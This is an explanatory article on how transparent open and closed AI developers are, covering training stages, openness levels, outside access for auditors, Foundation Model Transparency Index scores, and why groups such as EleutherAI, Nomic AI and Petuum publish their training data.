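# Transparency of open and closed AI developers, and what it lets outsiders test

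## What developers can publish and what outsiders can then check

Transparency in AI development is the degree to which the companies and institutes that build AI models let outsiders see what they built and how they built it. Some developers publish a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are required to run it) along with the training text, the code and the records of the training run. Others publish none of this and offer the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets outside software send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs). Researchers, auditors, regulators and journalists can test only what developers give them access to. Most of the debate concerns large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants.

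### How developers build a language model

Building a language model takes several stages, and each produces material that the developer could publish. The stages are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage in *Olmo 3* and released the resulting material.

Developers start by collecting text from crawled web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. They remove duplicates, filter what remains and decide how much of each source to use. For Olmo 3, Ai2 cleaned a pool of about nine trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drew from it a mix of about six trillion. A developer may repeat some documents from the pool and leave others out, so an outsider needs the mix to work out what text went into the model and how often. This stage produces the datasets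 and the code used to process them.

In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model predicts each next token in this text, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, this took nine and a half days on 512 graphics processors and then another 35 days on 1,024. The developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training, partly so that a crashed run can resume. The training software also logs the error, the speed and the restarts. After pretraining, Ai2 trained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen mainly for mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 100 billion that included very long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has had little training in answering requests.

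Olmo 3 gets that practice in later training. Ai2 trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software rewards good attempts. Each step has its own dataset, code and checkpoints. The team ran each step several times with different settings, so the published sequence is one of several it tried. Going from the start of training to a tested model took about 56 days. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, based on two dollars per processor-hour, which gives a rough idea of what an outsider would pay to repeat the run.

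Developers test their models throughout development. Ai2 built a suite of tests that works on small trial models and used the scores to guide its choices about the base model. This work produced test code, results and a tool for finding test questions in the training data. Companies whose models might help with weapons or cyberattacks hold more sensitive material. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a company could show an outside evaluator: full internal test reports, transcripts of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and analyses of how well the safeguards work.

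At release, the developer uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, offers the model through its own service, or does both. A service usually adds a system prompt, or standing instructions to the model, and often adds filters that screen inputs and outputs. Records of use accumulate from then on. Many developers also publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards.

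### Levels of openness

In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) sort most of this material into three bundles: weights, data and pipeline. Their definition of open data covers every training stage but allows gaps if the developer publishes a large portion of the data. Text written by another model also counts as training data, and the developer must explain how it generated that text. A developer can publish a list of web addresses instead of the data only if an outsider could largely rebuild the data pool from it. They still rate such a list as weaker than the data itself because pages change and disappear.

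The pipeline is everything else people need to understand how the developer built the model. It includes at least documentation and the code for processing data, training, testing and running the model. It can also include checkpoints, logs and exact settings, but Zingg and colleagues find no consensus on which of these an open pipeline needs, and developers vary in what they release. Ai2's list for Olmo 3 includes training logs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies another recent open release, lists checkpoints from every major stage, training configurations, data mixtures, training code and evaluation protocols.

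A yes or no on each of the three bundles gives eight combinations, but most models in common use fall into just three.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release, so outsiders can use it only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a current example. Zingg and colleagues classify the whole Claude family as closed, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 families.

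An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It made the model available immediately through its apps and API and promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. Until the weights were released that month, Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed model for outside testers. Zingg and colleagues class Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 models as open in weights but closed in data and pipeline.

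A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training code and documentation. Ai2 released five such models, called Olmicro, on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* lists the data, code and evaluation results, as well as 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Outsiders can also download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they cannot examine it as fully. Moonshot describes it as "3T-class", which means roughly three trillion weights. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion, about a thousand times fewer, though Ai2 made Olmicro small on purpose, for researchers with modest hardware.

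A few models fall in between. Zamba2, from the company Zyphra, has open weights and data but a closed pipeline, and Spain's ALIA has open weights and an open pipeline but closed data. The other three combinations pair closed weights with open data, an open pipeline or both, and Zingg and colleagues found no notable example of any of them as of October 2026. A plausible explanation is that a developer selling access to its model would help competitors build a rival if it published its pipeline, and would make copyright claims against it easier if it published its data.

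Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) rejects the common use of "open source" for any downloadable model, because the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for the term, also asks for the data recipe in its definition.

### Releasing artifacts and disclosing practices

Zingg and colleagues call a model "fully transparent" when its weights, data and pipeline are all open. The team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no disclosure criteria, uses the word differently. Its *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Transparency means releasing artifacts, such as weights and datasets, in the first usage and stating facts in the second.

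The facts in question are mostly about conduct. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, set out the areas where they want more disclosure:

- how a developer obtains its data, including what it licenses and what human labour it pays for
- which risks it looks for and what it does about them
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft
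- what testing took place before release, how much time and access outside testers had, and whether the developer paid them
- how people use the model once it is out

Nobody can determine these things from a model's weights. The training data may hint at some of them, but it doesn't show what the annotators were paid.

A developer can release a model's weights without publishing much about the model, or publish information while keeping the weights private. Meta released Llama 4 as an open-weight model but, as Stanford HAI notes, published no technical report for it. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, but it publishes an Economic Index on the kinds of task people bring to Claude, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as evidence on how the technology spreads. Closed developers can track usage more easily because queries to their models pass through their own service or a partner's,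 whereas a developer of open weights cannot easily follow the copies that other people run. For open models, Bommasani and colleagues suggest looking to the companies that host them, which can count downloads and queries.

Artifacts and disclosures also require different kinds of trust. Outsiders can run a published model and observe its behavior, but Zingg and colleagues stress that there is no practical way yet to prove that the published data and code produced the published weights. With a disclosure, outsiders have only the developer's statement until someone verifies it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that public information seldom gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They therefore want independent auditors to examine confidential material.

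### Who does the checking, and with what access

External oversight is scrutiny of a developer or model by people the developer does not control, such as researchers, auditors, regulators and journalists. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish these third parties from the developer's staff and contractors. They see outsiders' strengths as their large numbers, wide range of backgrounds and freedom from commercial ties.

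How much outsiders can find depends on their access to the model. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, so a tester can ask the model any number of questions and study the answers, but has to infer everything else. White-box access covers the weights and internal computations. It lets a tester record the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, or change the weights and see what happens. One common way to change the weights is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour.

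Most writers on the subject recognise some form of "grey-box" access between black-box and white-box, such as access to the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, but they disagree about what it includes. Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Brundage and colleagues count seeing it as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. A bigger disagreement concerns training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on how to investigate AI incidents, includes the training data and the pipeline in white-box access, so by its definition somebody who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro still lacks white-box access. The narrower definition is better for comparing developers because it separates who has the weights from who has the data. Brundage and colleagues put training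 data, source code, documentation and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model as separate from access to the model.

A closed developer can give an auditor white-box access to a model on its premises or under a confidentiality agreement, and Brundage and colleagues want this to become routine. The developer then decides who gets access, and it can also influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor may publish. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power has white-box access without needing the developer's permission, and the developer cannot revoke it.

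Each thing a developer might publish helps with a different question:

| Published item | Question an outsider can try to answer |
|---|---|
| Weights | What happens inside the model, and how does it behave after fine-tuning? |
| Training data | Did the training text include the test questions, a particular book or somebody's personal details? |
| Data-processing code | What did the developer filter out, and by what rule? |
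| Training code and settings | What changes if someone repeats a stage with one thing altered? |
| Checkpoints | When in training did an ability or a fault appear? |
| Training logs | Did the run go as the developer described it? |
| Test code and results | Does the score hold up when someone else runs the test? |
| System card | Which risks did the developer test for, and what safeguards did it add? |
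| Usage reports | Who uses the model, and for what? |

The first seven rows are artifacts and records from building the model, which open developers are more likely to release. The last two are disclosures that any developer, open or closed, can make.

### The claim about open developers

Bommasani and colleagues make a common claim in the policy debate, that developers of open models have so far been more transparent than developers of closed ones, and that open weights allow the deeper inspection that several kinds of safety and security research require. They add that releasing weights does not guarantee that a developer will disclose anything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) likewise treats openness and transparency as "meaningfully distinct".

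Open developers could disclose more than closed ones without the published material improving outside testing. Researchers can count what each company discloses, but even a strong correlation would not show whether opening a model leads a company to disclose more or whether organisations with a habit of publishing simply do both. It is harder to establish whether the published material improves testing, because that depends on which items the developer released and whether anyone outside has the skill, money and time to use them. A developer could publish terabytes of training text but nothing about its risk tests, or describe those tests at length without giving outsiders the means to repeat them.

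## How much more open developers disclose

Two studies count disclosures in enough detail to test the claim that open developers are more transparent. The FMTI scores both open and closed companies, but it leaves out the nonprofits and universities that develop many fully open models. An audit from October 2026 scores individual models, including fully open ones but no closed ones.

### How the index works

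*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* divides its 100 criteria into three domains. Each criterion covers one piece of information for a company to disclose about its flagship model. The 34 "upstream" criteria cover what went into the model, such as data sources, annotators' pay, computing power and cost. The 30 "model" criteria cover its size and architecture, its abilities, the risks the company tested for and how the company released it. The 36 "downstream" criteria cover who uses the model, what the company forbids them to do with it, and what happens when something goes wrong.

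The criteria are fairly specific. The 2025 edition asks for a list of the abilities the company aimed for in later training, and saying that a model can generate text earns nothing. A company gets the point for reproducible tests only if it publishes the code and the prompts. Other points are easier to earn, because a point means only that the company answered the question clearly. For example, a company that doesn't know how much energy its training run used because it rented the hardware can get the point by saying so and naming the provider.

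For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report covering all 100 criteria. Seven agreed. The team added six others it considered too important to leave out and wrote their reports itself from public documents. It also had an AI agent search for the same information. On average, the agent found material the researchers had overlooked on 13 criteria per company and missed material they had found on eight. Two researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

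Each company then received its draft scores and could reply. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 criteria on average, and scores rose by nearly ten points. The FMTI therefore partly measures a company's willingness to spend staff time on responding.

### Three editions, three averages

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The team changed its method each time, so the differences don't necessarily reflect changes in transparency.

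For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information on ten companies. In 2024 they asked developers to write their own reports, and many developers released new information when they did. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that this new information added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. For 2025 the team rewrote the criteria and made several of them stricter. Nine stayed the same, and 55 were new.

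Some of the fall in 2025 still looks real. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while Writer and IBM rose. Companies also became less willing to take part. The project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

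There appears to be no 2026 edition so far. The results page still shows the December 2025 scores, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports nothing on this point later than the 2025 decline. The latest scores therefore describe models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, which are all now well out of date.

### Open and closed companies in 2025

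These are the final scores for 2025, where an open company is one whose flagship model has open weights:

| Company | Model scored | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | FMTI team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
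| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | FMTI team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | FMTI team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | FMTI team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | FMTI team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | FMTI team | 14 |

The five open developers average 50.0 and the eight closed ones 34.9, a gap of about 15 points. Open developers also have higher averages in all three domains. But IBM has the highest score in FMTI history, and it raises the average of such a small group a lot. Without IBM, the open average is 38.8 and the gap shrinks to about four points. Removing the top company from only one group is a little unfair, though. Removing Writer, the top closed developer, as well lowers the closed average to 29.6 and makes the gap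 about nine points.

Comparisons that are less sensitive to one outlier favour open developers less. The median open developer scored 32 and the median closed developer 37. In 2024 the open median was 5.5 points higher than the closed median. If every open company in the 2025 table is paired with every closed one, the open company scores higher in 24 of the 40 pairs. Without IBM, it scores higher in half of the pairs (16 of 32).

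*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* divides the open developers into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models were far better known, average 30. (One passage of the paper gives 82.5 and 25.3, which don't match the final scores.) The company Writer came second overall without releasing its weights.

The total score also hides large differences by subject. The FMTI publishes each company's percentage on 15 topics, and averaging these for the two groups gives a more useful picture:

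| Topic | Open | Open without IBM | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model, such as size and architecture | 80% | 75% | 13% |
| How the company obtained its data | 52% | 40% | 18% |
| Size, make-up and availability of the data | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 40% | 25% | 17% |
| Risks and risk tests | 40% | 25% | 28% |
| Safeguards added to the model | 32% | 20% | 40% |
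| Monitoring after release | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Usage data | 20% | 5% | 28% |

Open developers score higher in the first four rows, whether or not IBM is included. The widest gap is in basic facts about the model, where every open company scored at least 75% and six of the eight closed ones scored zero. Some of that lead comes from releasing the weights. People who download a model can see how large it is and how its parts fit together, so the company has little reason to withhold those facts. The advantage on data is smaller and less consistent. DeepSeek and Alibaba each met two of the 12 criteria on obtaining data, one fewer than Anthropic.

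Closed developers score higher on safeguards, monitoring and usage data even with IBM in the open group. In the 2024 edition, which used the old criteria, Bommasani and colleagues reported that closed developers also did better on risks, safeguards and the enforcement of usage policies. They warned that this reflected the companies of the time and wasn't a permanent feature of closed development.

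### Explanations other than openness

The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. The FMTI team suggests that a company building a product on another company's model takes on the model's risks and so asks more questions about it than a chatbot user would. Among the nine companies that don't sell mainly to businesses, the three open ones average 30 and the six closed ones 28. The kind of customer a company has seems to matter more than whether it releases its weights, although 13 companies are too few to separate the two effects properly.

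Who wrote the report makes a similar difference. Companies that wrote their own average 54, and companies whose reports the researchers wrote average 25. A company can disclose information that outsiders could not find, such as the organisation chart of its model team. To see whether this explained the whole gap, the researchers looked at six criteria that a company can meet only by making something public, such as a change log or the model weights. Companies that wrote their own reports met an average of 4.6 of these, and the others met 3.5. So the companies that wrote their own reports were probably more open to begin with, and writing the report raised their scores further. Open companies still score higher within each group, by 64 to 47 where the company wrote the report and by 29 to 23 where the researchers did. Excluding IBM narrows the first gap to 49 to 47.

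Three companies switched between open and closed models across the last two editions, so each can be compared with itself, but the results are mixed. IBM and AI21 Labs had closed flagship models in 2024 and open ones in 2025. Both already disclosed a lot while their models were closed. AI21 Labs was among the top three in 2024, and IBM scored 64. After opening, IBM's score rose by 31 points and AI21 Labs' fell by nine. Mistral switched from the open Mistral 7B to the closed Mistral Medium 3. Its score dropped from 55 to 18, and it lost all its points for upstream disclosure. Mistral had also stopped writing its own report, and the criteria had changed for every company, so the whole drop can't be attributed to closing the weights.

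The two companies that raised the average for open developers in 2025 were therefore already disclosing a great deal before they released their flagship weights, which fits the idea that some organisations publish out of habit. In 2025, companies with open weights disclosed much more than closed companies about their models and somewhat more about how they had built them, but not reliably more about safeguards or use. Their overall lead depended heavily on IBM.

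### Fully open models

The FMTI leaves out most of the developers with the best claim to openness. It excludes nonprofit and academic developers because they are expected to behave differently from for-profit companies. That rules out Ai2 and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, which has published its models' training data and code. The 2025 edition also has no scores for Nomic AI or Petuum, two companies that have released training material. Of the 13 companies it scored, only IBM got the point for releasing code that others could use to train and run its model.

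Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, cover many of them. They applied the 24 FMTI criteria on pretraining to 41 entries from 17 model families. An entry is a single release or a group of versions with shared documentation. They excluded anything a developer had published about later training. Of the entries, 27 are open-weight. Islam and Zaman call the other 14 "open source/reproducible", which roughly corresponds to fully open.

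The open-weight entries averaged 5.19 out of 24, and the fully open ones averaged 16.07. The two groups don't overlap, since the highest open-weight score was 10 and the lowest fully open score was 14, for BLOOM. EleutherAI's Pythia scored 17 and its older GPT-NeoX scored 16. Amber and K2, from the LLM360 project that Petuum helped launch, scored 17 each, and the later K2-V2 scored 15. Cerebras-GPT had the highest score, 18. The sample includes no Nomic AI models.

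Islam and Zaman acknowledge that the criteria overlap with the definition of the groups. They put a release in the fully open group partly because its training code and data were available, then gave it points for publishing training code and for describing the data well enough to rebuild it. All 14 fully open entries met those two criteria, as well as the three on how the developer had processed the data. None of the 27 open-weight entries met the first two, and they averaged about one of the three on processing.

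A rough correction for the overlap is to drop all five criteria. On the remaining 19, fully open entries average about 11 and open-weight entries about four, so the overlap explains only about a third of the gap. The correction isn't perfect, because a developer that publishes its dataset can more easily answer other questions about the data, such as its size. But that is part of what outsiders gain from having the dataset, so it shouldn't count as a flaw in the evidence.

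No entry met all 24 criteria, and none met the criteria on outside access to the training data or on overlap between the training data and the test questions. The result on access seems odd because developers of fully open models do publish data. Islam and Zaman say that no entry qualified "under the applied requirements", and they stress that an entry can score zero on a criterion and still disclose a good deal of relevant information. Likewise, some developers had checked their training data for overlap with particular tests, but the criterion covers all the tests they report. No company met the overlap criterion in the 2025 FMTI either.

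None of the 14 fully open entries gave the mix of languages in its data in the form that the criterion requires, and only three gave the mix of subject areas. An outsider with the dataset could work out both, at some expense. The same is true of training compute, for which only two of the 41 entries got the point. Olmo 3 didn't, even though Ettinger and colleagues give the number of processors and how many days they ran. A missing point for a fully open model therefore often means that the reader has to do the calculation, whereas developers of open-weight models usually don't publish the information needed to do it.

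The scoring has weaknesses too. ChatGPT went through the documents first and proposed scores. Both authors then checked every score, but the second worked from the first's records, so there is no measure of how often two people scoring independently would agree. The selection of models also favours well-documented ones, because nearly every entry needed a technical report to qualify.

Fully open models lead by much less on a different checklist. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the documentation rules in the EU's AI Act. Apertus 70B, a fully open Swiss model, came first with 38 points out of 42, against an average of 26.9. Its smaller version scored 32, followed by eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft tied at 31, including the open-weight Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS. The Apertus team had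 designed the model with the AI Act in mind, so a good result was likely. In the pretraining audit, the same family scored 15, slightly below the fully open average. The size of fully open models' lead depends a lot on whether the questions cover training data or documentation more generally.

In the 2024 FMTI, Bommasani and colleagues scored a fully open model on the same list as closed ones. StarCoder, a code-writing model from the BigCode project, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, came first with 85 points out of 100 and met all 32 of that edition's upstream criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49. One open model isn't enough to compare the two groups, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives some idea of how closed companies would do in the pretraining audit, because most of the audit's criteria come from the index's upstream domain. In that domain, the index gave Midjourney and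 Mistral no points out of 34, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic at most three each. These scores would put them near the bottom of the audit, alongside the open-weight models Mistral 7B and Mixtral, which each scored one point out of 24.

### What gets lost from one release to the next

A developer can publish a detailed report on one model and a thin one on its successor. Islam and Zaman followed ten families with more than one entry:

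| Family | Type | Scores out of 24, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Falcon | Open-weight | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 5, 5, 4 |
| Llama | Open-weight | 10, 6, 8 |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 1, 1, 3 |
| Phi | Open-weight | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| K2 | Fully open | 17, 15 |
| Marin | Fully open | 16, 16 |
| OLMo | Fully open | 15, 17, 17 |

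Across the 24 steps from one entry to the next, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, entries lost 38 points that their predecessors had earned and gained 28 new ones, a net loss of ten. The open-weight families account for all of that net loss, since K2's fall of two points cancels OLMo's rise of two.

A developer's transparency score can stay level or rise even when it stops disclosing some things. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but the newer model gained three points and lost three others, including the one for naming the provider of its computing power. The loss of detail in Meta's Llama reports matters more to anyone investigating training data. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the share of training text drawn from each. The Llama 3.1 report explains how Meta cleaned and filtered the data, for which the Llama 2 report earned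 no points, but it gives proportions only for broad categories of text. Someone checking whether a particular collection of books was in the training data would learn more from the first report.

Islam and Zaman carried information forward from an earlier report only if the newer one said it still applied, so a developer could lose a point without deleting anything if it kept the same procedure but didn't mention it. They also scored every release on what was public in 2026, which left more time for documentation of older models to accumulate. Both choices make the decline look somewhat steeper.

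The FMTI records cases where a company answered a question one year and not the next. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens and gave figures for computing power, energy and emissions. It gave none of these for the open-weight model it submitted in 2025. Meta had reported using 16,000 processors for its earlier model. For Llama 4, it gave the type of processor and the total hours, but not the number of processors.

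Downloads have also shifted toward models whose training data isn't public. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the full download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, from June 2020 to August 2025. It covers the 200 most downloaded models in each week, a total of 2,875 models that account for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators recorded whether each model's training data was public. Models with public training data made up 79.3% of these downloads up to 2022, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and just under 40% in the first eight months of 2025. Over the same period, the share for models whose developers didn't disclose the data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%, exceeding the share for models with public data for the first time in 2025.

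These figures track what people download, so they can fall without any developer becoming more secretive. Until 2022, roughly three quarters of downloads were of models that read and classify text, such as Google's BERT, which are small by today's standards. By 2025 these made up about a third, while diffusion models, which mostly generate images, had grown from almost nothing to about a fifth. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models to run more efficiently also account for over a fifth of downloads of recent models. Longpre and colleagues link the decline to commercial pressure, arguing that developers have more reason to withhold information about larger, more valuable models. That is plausible, but download shares alone can't distinguish the effect of commercial pressure from that of the change in the kinds of model people want.

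Whatever the cause, researchers who pick a popular model to study are now less likely to find its training data available. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Ai2 and a few others publish theirs, so researchers who need the data often have to work with a less widely used model.

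## Why EleutherAI, Nomic AI and Petuum publish what closed labs withhold

EleutherAI, Nomic AI and Petuum have all published training data and code for their models, even though doing so takes staff time and storage and lets competitors and potential plaintiffs read the material for free. Their reasons differed. By late 2026, only EleutherAI was clearly still doing this. Nomic has turned to a new market and may have stopped publishing training data. Petuum's open-model project now belongs to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi.

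### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. They wanted to build a public copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI let outsiders use only through an API. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join, there was no formal membership, and nearly all research discussion took place in public channels.

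At the end of 2020, EleutherAI released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. It then released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights, in early 2022. Each was the largest public English model of its kind when it came out. In 2023 it released Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, along with 154 checkpoints for each model and the order in which the models processed their training data. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

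EleutherAI's early contributors worked unpaid. Companies including CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and Stability AI gave money or computing power, as did the investor Nat Friedman. Phang and colleagues admit that volunteers often lost interest or delivered late. In early 2023 the group became a nonprofit research institute because, it said, most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a 40-hour job. More than 20 of them went full time, and The NonProfit Times reported that donations and grants funded this work. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers.

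EleutherAI no longer tries to release the largest public model. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the group would concentrate on interpretability, alignment and evaluation, since researchers could by then get large models elsewhere. It still publishes data, and in June 2025 it announced the Common Pile, a training dataset of openly licensed text.

### Nomic AI

Nomic is a company that used its open releases to win customers. In February 2024 it released Nomic Embed, an embedding model, which turns a passage of text into a list of numbers so that software can find other passages with a similar meaning. Nomic (2024) released the weights and training code under the Apache 2.0 license. It also offered the training data, about 235 million pairs of related texts such as forum questions and their answers, but people needed an account on its Atlas platform to download the full set.

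The announcement compared the model with two of OpenAI's embedding models and reported better results on two of three benchmarks. It also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could audit the older OpenAI model's training data. In *Nomic Embed*, Nussbaum calls Nomic's model the first fully reproducible one to beat both OpenAI models at that text length. A year later, Nomic released a multilingual version trained on 1.6 billion pairs, according to Willison's *Nomic Embed Text V2* (2025). Nomic again made the data, weights and code available.

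In November 2025, Nomic (2025) announced a shift to building AI for architects, engineers and construction firms. Its chief executive, Andriy Mulyar, promised to keep releasing specialised models but didn't mention publishing their training data. By January, Nomic (2026) was describing itself as a platform for that industry.

Nomic still releases some work openly. Its research page lists AEC-Bench, a set of 196 test tasks based on construction work, with the test code under Apache 2.0. But outsiders can't learn from test code how Nomic trained its models. The most useful training material for the new business is probably clients' drawings and project files, which would be much harder for Nomic to publish than forum posts.

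### Petuum and LLM360

Petuum started in 2016 as a spin-off from Carnegie Mellon University, selling infrastructure for machine learning. By October 2017 it had raised $108 million, most of it in a round led by a SoftBank subsidiary (Spice, 2017, *CMU Spinoff Petuum Receives $93M in New Round of Funding*). Eric Xing, now president of MBZUAI, headed the company.

In December 2023, researchers from Petuum, MBZUAI and several American universities launched LLM360, a project to release language models with everything used to make them. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) presented two models, Amber and CrystalCoder, with 6.7 billion weights each. The researchers released 360 checkpoints for Amber and divided its training data into 360 matching pieces, so that others can see which data the model was trained on between one checkpoint and the next.

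K2-65B, a model about ten times larger, followed in May 2024. MBZUAI named Petuum as a partner in its announcement, *Large language model K2-65B launches globally* (2024). In *LLM360 K2* (2025), Liu, Tan and colleagues released the weights and code under Apache 2.0 and the exact sequence of training data under ODC-By, which covers the curated collection but not the texts inside it. They also published checkpoints from two points where the training error had suddenly jumped, because other developers run into the same problem and rarely describe it.

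Petuum had no visible part in the next large model, K2-V2, which came out in December 2025. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) lists MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) as the only affiliation. But five of the six researchers who gave Petuum as an affiliation in the K2-65B report are also K2-V2 contributors. The page for the older model, LLM360's *K2*, is now in IFM's section of Hugging Face. Petuum still seems to be in business. The job site Simplify lists it with 11 to 50 employees and the same $108 million in funding as in 2017.

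MBZUAI has kept up the practice. In September 2026, it announced K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion weights, and called it the largest fully open release in history (MBZUAI, 2026). The description was premature. The next day, the German site KIberblick found that the public could not download the main training datasets (*K2 Horizon*, 2026). IFM said on its page for the largest model, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that it would release the model's data, training code and earlier checkpoints later. By mid-November, Xing's *K2-Horizon* (2026) listed the pretraining data, training logs, code and checkpoints from every stage as part of the release.

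### What they gain by publishing

EleutherAI makes things for other researchers to use, so a secret dataset would be of little value to it. Stella Biderman, its executive director, explained this to a US Senate forum on AI in 2023. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she recalled Minerva, a mathematics model that Google developed in 2022 but did not let mathematicians use. After she told a workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing it, a dozen academics came up to thank her. EleutherAI now reports over 200 papers from its research and more than 100 million downloads of its models.

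Ai2 has a similar motive. In 2024 Nathan Lambert, then a year into his job there, wrote in *Why I build open language models*, published on Interconnects, that its OLMo models were best understood as research infrastructure. He described much of the work, such as documentation and maintaining large datasets, as boring but necessary if others are to build on it. Ai2's small Olmicro models serve the same purpose.

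Publishing also helps these groups recruit. EleutherAI offered no salaries at first and recruited through its public server. Phang and colleagues describe newcomers with little background in computing who were leading projects within weeks. Other groups could take an idea from the server and publish it first without giving credit, a risk Phang and colleagues considered acceptable. Lambert ended his essay by urging engineers at large companies to work on open models instead of waiting for their stock options.

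Nomic's reasons were commercial. It earned money from a paid API, an enterprise version of Atlas and hosting on Amazon's cloud marketplace. Customers could run the model themselves for free, but many companies would rather pay someone to do it. Nomic told potential buyers that businesses needed AI they could fully audit, which made the published data a selling point against OpenAI. This approach works best when the model is cheap to train and the company makes its money on something else.

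Petuum's commercial reasons are harder to establish. A company that sells infrastructure for machine learning benefits when more organisations train their own models, but the LLM360 papers justify openness by its value to research. Liu, Qiao and colleagues complain that secrecy forces each team to rediscover details others have already worked out. *Crystal (2024)*, the later paper on CrystalCoder, adds that because training is so expensive, most of what people learn from it stays inside a few organisations.

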